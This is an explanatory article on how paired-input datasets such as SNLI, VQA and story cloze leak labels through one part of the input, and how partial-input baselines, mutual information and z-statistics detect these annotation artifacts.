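# Models that answer from part of a paired input: detecting, testing and repairing the shortcut

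## Paired inputs and labels that one part gives away

In many machine learning tasks, a model receives a paired input, which has two or more parts, and must predict a label, the correct answer, that depends on how the parts relate. A model may have to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer a question about a photograph, score a reply to a prompt, or choose a robot's next movement from an instruction and a camera view. No part should determine the label by itself, but in many datasets one part alone predicts it well. A model can then score well while ignoring the rest of the input, and its score will overstate how well it does the task.

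In natural language inference, the model receives a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. In the example, the premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since a woman and two men make three. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It leaves open whether she sells the sticks to provide for her family.

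The last hypothesis hints at its label even when the premise is hidden, because it contains the word "not", and workers who have to write a false sentence often negate something. A reader who guessed "contradiction" from that word alone would be right more often than one who guessed without seeing either sentence.

Visual question answering pairs a question with an image. The first version of the VQA dataset is a large collection of questions that people asked about photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer to its questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about objects that were not there. For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes", without using the image or the rest of the question, would score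 87%.

### Cues, baselines and full-input models

The word "not" and the opening "Is there a clock" are partial-input cues, which are features of one part that predict the label without the other part. A cue that comes from the way people or models wrote the data is an annotation artifact. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such artifacts in inference data written by language models.

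A cue can be an artifact even if there is a natural reason for it. Negation is a natural way to contradict somebody, but Potts, in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, calls it an artifact because one could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels without confusing any human reader. An artifact also doesn't make any single item wrong, and the item about the bamboo sticks is a good one. The pattern appears only across thousands of items. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, this is why people who inspect examples one by one cannot catch it, while a learning algorithm finds it easily.

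To look for cues, researchers build a partial-input baseline, a model that they train or prompt without one part of the input. For language inference, they usually use a hypothesis-only baseline, which leaves out the premise. A full-input model receives every part but may not use them all.

Developers divide a dataset into a training split, from which the model learns, and a test split, which they hold back to score it. The chance level is the accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. The majority baseline always gives the most common label, and on SNLI it scores 34.3%, just above chance. The gap is much larger on VQA, which allows free-form answers. Uniform guessing scores almost zero there, but always answering "yes" scores 27.4%. A partial-input baseline has found a cue only if it clearly beats the majority baseline, as the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan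 and colleagues did when it labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly.

Either part of a paired input can give away the label. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests in which a model must notice that a question about an image has no answer. In one set of items, the question text alone perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable cases, because the test's builders had made the unanswerable ones by removing answer options or filling in templates. In another, the image alone did so, because the builders had left visible traces when they masked part of the picture. Widely used visual tests also have this problem. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 such tests in *MMGist* and discarded 40.7% of them because five recent models could answer those items too often from the text alone.

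Findings like these invite three different questions, and discussions of shortcuts often run them together:

- Does one part predict the label? This is a fact about the data.
- Does a given full-input model arrive at its answers that way? This is a fact about the model.
- Does its reliance on the cue cost it accuracy on new data? This depends on the model and on the data it meets.

### What one part tells about the label

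Information theory gives the question about the data an exact form. Call the label Y, the premise A and the hypothesis B. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label in bits, and two equally likely labels make one bit. H(Y | B) is the average uncertainty that remains after one has read the hypothesis. The difference between them is the mutual information I(Y; B), the amount that the hypothesis tells about the label. The chain rule then splits what both parts tell together:

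I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B)

The information the pair carries about the label equals the information in the hypothesis plus whatever the premise adds once the hypothesis is known. The first term on the right is H(Y) − H(Y | B) and the second is H(Y | B) − H(Y | A, B), so H(Y | B) cancels and the sum is H(Y) − H(Y | A, B), the information in the pair. The second term is the most a model can gain by reading the premise after using everything in the hypothesis.

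In an invented dataset of 1,000 items, 500 are labeled "contradiction" and 500 "other". The word "not" appears in the hypotheses of 300 contradictions (60%) and 100 others (20%). A rule that answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not", and "other" when it doesn't, gets 300 contradictions and 400 others right, for an accuracy of 70%.

The calculation in bits starts from the two groups that the word creates. Of the 400 hypotheses with "not", three quarters are contradictions, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about each. Of the 600 without it, one third are contradictions, which leaves 0.918 bits. The weighted average is 0.875 bits. The labels began with one bit of uncertainty, so the cue has supplied 0.125 bits, and 0.875 remain for the premise. (This assumes that the two sentences together always settle the label and that the hypothesis holds no other cue.)

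If "not" instead appears in 95% of contradictions and 5% of the other items, the same rule gets 950 items right, and using the premise can correct at most the remaining 50.

| "not" in contradictions / in others | Accuracy from the cue alone | Bits from the cue | Bits left for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% | 70% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 95% / 5% | 95% | 0.71 | 0.29 |

A rule that predicts the label from one part of the input can be fairly accurate and still provide little information about the label. With two equally common labels, a rule that is right 70% of the time is two fifths of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, but it provides only about an eighth of the one bit needed to determine the label, because each item's label remains quite uncertain. So even when a one-part baseline's accuracy looks alarming, most of the information may still have to come from the other part.

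No single word in SNLI is nearly as common as this "not". *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that the negation words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest features for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model. But Gururangan and colleagues found that each of the five words most specific to contradiction occurs in at most 3.2% of contradicting hypotheses. The 67% comes from many weak cues combined, and B in the chain rule stands for the whole hypothesis, including all of these cues.

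The order of the terms also matters. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label under every premise, so a premise alone carries almost no information about the label, and a premise-only baseline should score close to chance. The premise becomes informative when it is compared with a hypothesis, so I(Y; A) can be zero while I(Y; A | B) is large. When Y is a robot's action, A the instruction and B the camera view, I(Y; A | B) limits what the instruction can add to the camera view. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces robots' neglect of language to training data in which instructions vary far less than images do.

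Classical mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) points out that encrypting a sentence doesn't change how much information it holds about its label, but stops an ordinary model from using that information. The paper instead measures usable information, which replaces each entropy with the lowest average loss, in bits, that a chosen family of models can reach. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends this measure to what one source adds to a baseline source, defined as the loss with the baseline alone minus the loss with both. The baseline's information and the added information still sum to the total, because the loss with the baseline alone cancels, as the middle quantity did above. These amounts now depend on the model family as well as the dataset, so a premise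 may hold 0.875 bits in principle but offer a weak model far fewer.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, ran this kind of calculation on tweets that annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Each input was a single text, but the same arithmetic applies to pairs. The full tweets gave a small language model 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words gave it 0.563, so everything else in the tweets added less than a tenth of a bit.

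### What a trained model does with the cue

None of these quantities describes a particular full-input model. A partial-input baseline is trained separately, and Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, stress that its score shows what the data contain, not what a full-input model has learned. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the case to a student whose practice questions happen to allow cheating. The student has to cheat if the teacher hides half of each question, but may still learn to answer properly when the whole question is visible.

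Their experiment suggests that this can happen. A hypothesis-only model reached 70% on SNLI, and the same architecture with the premise reached 91%. They then took 300 SNLI items that a simple cue-based model could solve and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The full-input model gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42% of cases, so "they don't" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

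Elazar and colleagues found that how much models rely on the cue varies with the dataset. They replaced each premise with one from a random other item and counted how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed, as it should when the two sentences are unrelated. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more genres of text, the prediction changed in only 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. On SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with passages that may or may not contain the answer, the figure was 98% or more for nearly every model. Partial-input baselines did well on both datasets, so the cue was available in both, but only the models trained on MultiNLI relied on it heavily.

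### What happens on new data

A test is in-distribution when its items come from the same source and procedure as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A test split is normally in-distribution, so any cue in the training split is also in the test split, and relying on that cue doesn't lower a model's test score.

In the invented dataset, "not" appears in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other, so a model that only checks for the word scores 95% on the test split. A model that compares the sentences and makes a few mistakes could get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. On new data where "not" is equally common under both labels, the word-checking model's accuracy falls to 50%. If the new data reverse the pattern, it falls to 5%. The model that compares the sentences may keep its accuracy in both cases.

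New data can expose the shortcut, however, only if the cue no longer predicts the label in them. MultiNLI has a second test set that is out-of-distribution in the sense that its genres are absent from the training split. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the new ones, against majority baselines of about 35% on both. The subject matter had changed, but workers had written the hypotheses in the same way, so the cue remained. Good results on new genres are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't depend on the cue.

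Goyal and colleagues weakened the language cues in VQA by collecting, for most questions, a second image that was similar to the first but gave the question a different answer. The strongest model they tested, trained on the original data, scored 60.4% on the original test items and 54.2% on the new balanced ones. They read the drop as confirmation that models had learned the language cues, but part of it may have arisen because similar images are hard for any model to tell apart. A cleaner comparison keeps the balanced test fixed and changes only the training data. The same model scored 56.1% when trained on a balanced set of about the original size. By that comparison, the skewed training data accounts for about two points of the drop, and the other four could reflect harder images, cues that survived the balancing, or both.

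## How the collection process puts the cue into the data

Whether one part of an input reveals the label depends largely on the order in which people or programs produced the parts and what they knew at the time. A writer who already has the label will shape the text to fit it. A person who asks about a photograph while looking at it has already seen the answer, so the question may hint at it.

### Writing a text to fit a label

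SNLI's builders got equal numbers of each label by assigning the labels before anyone wrote a hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw captions of photographs but not the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave these examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field": "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

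This design keeps cues to the label out of the premise but not out of the hypothesis, because the worker writes the hypothesis already knowing the label. Some ways of fitting the label work for almost any caption. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly every description of an activity, and "nobody" contradicts nearly every caption that mentions a person, so a worker in a hurry can reuse them.

Gururangan and colleagues traced these habits by computing the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))]. This is zero when the word and label occur together as often as expected by chance, and it grows as the word concentrates under one label. For entailment, workers replaced specific terms with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", and an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added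 details that the caption neither stated nor ruled out, such as a purpose, a cause or a modifier like "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For contradictions, they negated the caption or named an incompatible activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

The worked example may have encouraged some of this. It contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and each became typical of the label it illustrates. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that the phrase "nobody is", the most extreme case of the negation habit, occurred only in contradictions.

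Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only model can't detect that overlap without the premise, but it can use the shorter length that results from the deletions.

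Together, these habits explain how the hypothesis-only classifier could reach 67% on SNLI by counting only words and pairs of adjacent words. Other inference datasets have the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a survey in which hypothesis-only models beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets.

### How full-input models did on the hard subset

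Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an easy subset, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard subset, which it had got wrong. They trained three of the strongest inference models of the time on the ordinary training data, with both sentences visible, and scored them on each subset.

| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MultiNLI: all | MultiNLI: easy | MultiNLI: hard |
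|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(The MultiNLI columns use the test set with familiar genres.)

All three models lost at least 20 points between the easy and hard subsets. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and owed most of their success to the easy items. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because easy items make up 67% of the SNLI test set. Most of the best model's correct answers would have been on easy items even if it had ignored the cues, and the actual share was about 72%.

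The gap itself is better evidence, though it has more than one possible cause. On hard items the cues often point to the wrong label, which would mislead a model that trusted them. But ambiguous and mislabelled items, which are difficult for any model, also tend to end up among a classifier's errors. The hard scores also show that the models did more than follow the cues. The hard subset consists of the word-counting classifier's mistakes, so a model that copied that classifier would score zero on it, and the best model scored 72.7%.

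The hard subset has cues too. If every contradiction containing "no" is easy and is removed, the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word now predicts those labels. Gururangan and colleagues gave this as one reason not to repair a training set by deleting its easy items. They also noted that a model can learn true facts from many easy items, such as that a dog is an animal.

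### Does the writing task cause the cue?

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) provide evidence that the task itself is responsible for the strategies in SNLI, rather than hurried, poorly supervised workers. They employed 19 professional annotators and regularly gave them feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. The annotators used premises from Wikipedia to produce several training sets of 8,500 examples, each under a different writing procedure.

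| What the annotators did | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrote three hypotheses in blank boxes, as for MultiNLI | 57.9% |
| Did the same with a whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3% |
| Edited a sentence similar to the premise | 45.1% |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4% |

Even supervised professionals, when given blank boxes, left about as strong a cue as the MultiNLI crowd. A MultiNLI sample of the same size gave 56.8%. Of the professionals' 255 hypotheses containing "never", 231 were contradictions. When the annotators started from a copy of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. One annotator, for example, changed "believed to promote" to "believed to demote". Most of the words in an edited hypothesis come from the premise, so the writer's habits have less influence on it.

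Bad labels could also lower a hypothesis-only score, because nothing predicts a random label. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) raised this possibility for its own new procedures, which also gave lower scores. But bad labels explain the editing result poorly, because moving from blank boxes to edited premises cut hypothesis-only accuracy by 17.5 points and the accuracy of a model that saw both sentences by only 1.9.

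Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues also used each set as preliminary training for other language tasks, and the blank-box data helped most. With it, a RoBERTa model averaged 72.2 on the SuperGLUE collection of tasks, compared with 69.6 with the edited premises. Free writing seems to give training data useful variety as well as artifacts.

### Right and wrong endings

A builder who suspects that writers differ in style may have the same person write both the right answer and the wrong one. In the story cloze test, for example, a model reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. The same worker wrote both endings after reading the four sentences, and each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own. Other workers rated the completed stories, and the builders kept only those in which the right ending was coherent and the wrong one was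 not. Nine baselines, including some that used surface features, scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless found a strong cue in the endings. The official training set had only right endings, so they trained on the smaller development set, which has both right and wrong ones. Their logistic regression classifier did not take the stories as input. It used the ending's length, its four-character sequences, and its word sequences with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part-of-speech tag.

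The classifier labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly, against 50% by chance. The actual test is easier, because exactly one ending in each pair is right. When the classifier gave both endings the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the label with the lower confidence. This brought accuracy to 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best published system. A neural language model that was given the stories scored 67.7%.

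People evidently write differently when they are trying to write a wrong ending. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words on average, against 8.47) and used adjectives and the word "and" more often. Wrong endings were more likely to begin with a proper name and used more negative words, such as "hates". In one item, John has been acting silly to impress a girl at work. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance", and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected".

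The workers who wrote the training stories wrote all five sentences, so they were ending their own story rather than somebody else's. The classifier distinguished their endings from the right endings in the test with 68.5% accuracy, although both kinds were good, and from the wrong endings with 75.6% accuracy. So a builder who takes correct answers from an existing text and commissions only the wrong ones is likely to create a larger cue than one who commissions both.

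More careful instructions to writers may reduce such cues. COPA, another test of common sense, gives a statement such as "I put my plate in the sink" and two possible causes, "I finished eating" and "I skipped dinner". Its writers had to be as brief as possible and avoid proper names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, but the low score may partly reflect the small dataset, which has 1,000 items.

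### Questions from people who can see the image

The cue in VQA's questions came from selection, since people asked mostly about what they could see. They did not write the questions to fit a given answer.

Suppose that one photograph in twenty contains a clock. For "yes" to be the answer to 98% of the questions about clocks, people must be about 930 times as likely to ask about a clock when one is there. If they asked without looking, the answer would be "yes" 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. An answer that is "yes" 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1, which are 49 × 19, or about 930, times as high.

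By the chain rule, when 98% of the answers are "yes", the image can supply only 0.14 bits. For questions beginning "Do you see a", where 87% of the answers are "yes", it can supply 0.56 bits if every other answer is "no". The builder has to balance the answers within each type of question. Attaching the same questions to random photographs wouldn't be enough, because "no" would then be right 95% of the time and a model could still guess the answer from the question.

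Models used these skews. Schwartz and colleagues noted that by 2017, simple programs that relied mostly on the text of the question were competitive with the best visual question answering systems.

### Wrong options from a program

Many multiple-choice tests need several wrong options, or distractors, for every right answer, and builders often use a program to supply them. The program may take them from the answers to other questions. These distractors are real answers in a natural style, but a model can use how often they appear to identify them as wrong.

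Suppose a test has 100 different answers and "two" is correct for 20% of the questions. For each question, a program picks three wrong options at random from the other 99 answers. "Two" appears as a wrong option in about 2.4% of questions (3/99 of the remaining 80%), so when it is among the options, it is correct about 89% of the time. A choices-only baseline, which sees the options but not the question, could learn this from the counts.

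A program can also make distractors by altering the right answer, which leaves a different cue. If the answer is "red bicycle" and the program produces "blue bicycle", "green bicycle" and "red car", only the right answer shares a word with each of the others, so a model could find it without the question.

Builders now also ask language models for distractors. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) gave several models a question and its correct answer and asked them for wrong options. The models' distractors resembled one another and generally differed from human-written ones. A test that combines human-written answers with model-written distractors may therefore have one recognizable style for right answers and another for wrong ones. The study measured only the resemblance, not how often a choices-only baseline could exploit it.

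Automatic editing also caused the leaks that *From Knowing to Abstaining* found in unanswerable image questions. An older inference dataset, SICK, had a milder version of the problem. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2015 that its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns, and Gururangan and colleagues cite work in which negation and word overlap strongly predicted its labels.

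### Language models as writers

The writing task that produced SNLI's cues also produces cues when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* tested this replacement, as did its longer successor by Proebsting and Poliak (2025), *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B received essentially the same instructions as SNLI's workers, and each wrote hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the corresponding human-written data.

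Bad labels don't explain the difference. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.) But GPT-4's sentences were highly repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. A simple classifier given only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on every model-written set but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. SNLI mixes the habits of 2,500 people, which may be why no small set of words predicts its labels as well.

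The models' hypotheses also had many of the same patterns as the crowd workers'. A classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on other human-written ones. Some of the shared vocabulary came from the worked example about the dogs. Mistral began to rely on "There" for entailments and on "sitting" and "couch" for contradictions, which all appear in the example sentences for those labels.

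These experiments used models from 2023 and did not filter their output. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports similar results with two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and with human checks on the labels. The models wrote some items from MultiNLI's instructions and sample pairs, and others from instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. A simple classifier trained on human-written MultiNLI hypotheses scored 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, 65.5% on the new items in MultiNLI's style, and 41.9% on the items written to avoid cues.

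An explicit instruction can remove much of the familiar cue, but it may leave others. The classifier had learned only MultiNLI's patterns, so it would not detect a new habit that the instructions had created. The cue-avoiding hypotheses were longer, for instance. Each score is also uncertain by seven or eight points, because there were only 168 items in one style and 148 in the other.

The cues in these new items were strong enough to help full-input models. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, each of eight language models kept more of its above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested that way. The eight models still scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without the familiar cues, so they didn't need the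 cues to do well.

### Which part to suspect

The first step with a new dataset is to find out who or what produced each part of the input. A part may leak the label if its producer knew the label, or if different procedures produced it for different labels.

| Collection design | Part most likely to leak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writers receive a premise and a label, and write the hypothesis | Hypothesis | Each label has its own convenient words and sentence lengths |
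| Writers edit a copy of the premise to fit a label | Hypothesis, but less | Most words come from the premise, though the edits can still follow a habit |
| The same writer produces a right and a wrong ending | Endings | Trying to be wrong changes a person's style |
| Right answers come from existing text and wrong ones from new writing | Answer options | Any difference between the two sources follows the label |
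| People ask questions while looking at the image | Question | They mostly ask about what is there |
| A program samples wrong options from other items | Answer options | Common right answers are rare among the wrong options |
| A program alters the right answer to make wrong ones | Answer options | The right answer has the most in common with the rest |
| A program deletes or masks something to create one of the labels | The altered part | The traces occur under that label only |
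| A language model writes text for a given label | The model's text | The model repeats a few phrases and copies words from its prompt |

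## Running a partial-input baseline

The history of a dataset suggests which part might give away the label. To find out whether it does, and how strongly, a researcher runs a partial-input baseline:

1. List the parts of the input. A reading test, for example, may have a passage, a question and a set of answer options.
2. Remove one part at a time and leave the rest as it was.
3. Choose a learner, which may be anything from a word-counting classifier to a large language model.
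4. Train the learner on the reduced inputs with their original labels, or prompt a model that already knows how to answer such questions.
5. Score it on items that it did not see in training.
6. Compare the score with chance, with the majority baseline, and with the same learner's score on the full input.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025) reports a rerun on SNLI with all the numbers needed for the last step. ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model pretrained on general text, reached 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Chance is 33.3%, so the hypothesis alone took the model about halfway from chance to its full-input score.

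The two runs differ only in what the model reads. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* writes the hypothesis-only version as

p̂ = softmax(U · ELECTRA(h) + c)

Here h is the hypothesis, ELECTRA(h) is the list of numbers the model turns it into, and U and c are learned weights that produce a score for each of the three labels. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training lowers the average of −log p̂(correct label) over the examples.

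### Deleting, replacing or shortening a part

The simplest way to remove a part is to delete it or replace it with an empty string or a blank image. This works well if the model also trains on reduced inputs. A model trained only on complete inputs may do badly on a blank premise just because its training data had none.

Part of an input can't be deleted when the answer has to come from it, as when a model must mark a phrase in a passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) therefore replaced parts of the input, which required no changes to the models. For the passage-only runs, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. For the question-only runs, they gave the model a passage of random words with the candidate answers scattered among them.

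Four of the tests in the table below ask the model to fill a blank in a sentence. In the Children's Book Test, the sentence follows a 20-sentence extract. In CNN, it summarizes a news article, and in Who-did-What, it comes from a second article about the same events. In SQuAD, the model marks a phrase in a paragraph, and the F1 score measures how much the words in that phrase overlap with those in the correct answer.

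| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On Who-did-What, a model given only the passage, without the sentence it had to complete, chose the right person 52.2% of the time. Guessing would have scored roughly 30%, since there were 3.5 candidates on average. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models had memorized facts about particular people. CNN's builders had replaced all names with neutral markers to prevent this, and Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in tests. Even so, the passage-only model scored 38.3% on CNN, where an article mentions about 26 candidates and guessing would score around 4%.

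They also examined bAbI, a set of 20 small reading tasks that a program generates from templates. Passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 of the 20. On one task, the passage-only model reached 60% and the full-input model only 39%. Extra information can't hurt an ideal learner, so that result reflects how badly the full-input model had learned the task more than it reflects the passage.

A weak full-input model can make part of the input look unnecessary. When predicting missing names in the Children's Book Test, one type of network scored 35.0% with the full input and 29.1% with the question alone, so the passage added only about six points. The stronger network in the table gained 24 points from the passage.

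The same caution applies to tests that shorten a part instead of removing it. Kaushik and Lipton found that one network did about as well on most of the Children's Book Test with the last sentence of the extract as with all 20, and suggested that the other 19 might be unnecessary. But that network correctly identified only 22.6% of the missing names with the whole extract, so it may have been unable to use the other sentences. Shortening is still useful with a capable model, because it shows how much of a part the items require. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) propose it as a tool for people who write language exams in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*. Their systems beat chance by a wide margin with part of the passage or none, and the researchers attribute this to world knowledge.

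### Choosing the learner

A partial-input score is a lower bound on how well that part of the input predicts the label, because a better model might score higher. A newer, pretrained model is not always the stronger baseline. On SNLI, the word-counting classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got 67% from the hypothesis alone in 2018, several points more than ELECTRA-Small got in 2025. It makes sense to run at least one simple classifier and one pretrained model and to report the higher score. The simple classifier trains in seconds and its weights show which words it uses, while a pretrained model can also use grammar and meaning.

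*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tests the same kind of model on ten inference datasets. The model is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, followed by a small classifier. In two of the datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In five, people judged pairs that mostly came from programs or existing text. Programs made the other three by converting data from other language tasks.

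| Dataset | Origin | Examples | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written for a label | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Written for a label | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 |
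| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI fit the account of how writers leave cues. The four zero gains are harder to interpret. They come from the four smallest datasets, where the network gave the most common label every time. The hypotheses in those datasets may contain no cue, or a few thousand examples may have been too few for this network to find one.

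For DPR, the second explanation is much more likely. Its premises contain an ambiguous pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and each hypothesis repeats the premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person could judge that hypothesis without the premise, since it contains nearly everything the premise does. But the best published system scored only 49.5% when given both sentences, so models of the time couldn't do the task. The hypothesis-only score of 50% therefore isn't evidence that the hypotheses are uninformative.

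A high score can also have causes other than annotators' habits. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of 80.6% by six points. SPR's hypotheses come from templates such as "X was sentient", and the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues regard this as knowledge about the world. The model can still answer those items without the premise, but no annotator's habit caused this, and rewriting the sentences in a different style wouldn't change it.

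FN+ has a different cue, the grammar of the hypothesis. A program made each hypothesis by swapping one word of the premise for a supposed paraphrase, and bad swaps often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked by hand 100 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly. Of the 50 labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 labelled as not entailed. Few single words in FN+ strongly predict a label, so a classifier that only counted words might have missed this cue.

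### Finding the cue

Once a baseline beats the majority class, the next step is to find out what information it uses. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used to trace workers' habits, can be written as log [p(label | word) / p(label)]. When all labels are equally common, it ranks words only by the share of their occurrences that carry the label. A word that appears once therefore gets the highest possible value for the label it appears with. Researchers usually avoid this by ignoring words below an arbitrary frequency.

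Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cutoff with a statistical test. Suppose that a word appears n times and that a fraction p̂ of those appearances carry a given label. If the word had nothing to do with the label, the fraction should be close to p₀, which is one third in SNLI. The z-statistic measures the gap in units of the variation that chance alone would produce:

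z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

If a word appears in 400 hypotheses and 220 of them are contradictions, p̂ is 0.55 and the gap is 0.217. The denominator is √(0.222 / 400), or 0.0236, so z is about 9.2. Chance would give about 133 contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 9.

The next table compares that word with a rare one and a very common one, both invented.

| Appearances | Contradictions | Pointwise mutual information (bits) | z |
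|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 (75%) | 1.17 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 220 (55%) | 0.72 | 9.2 |
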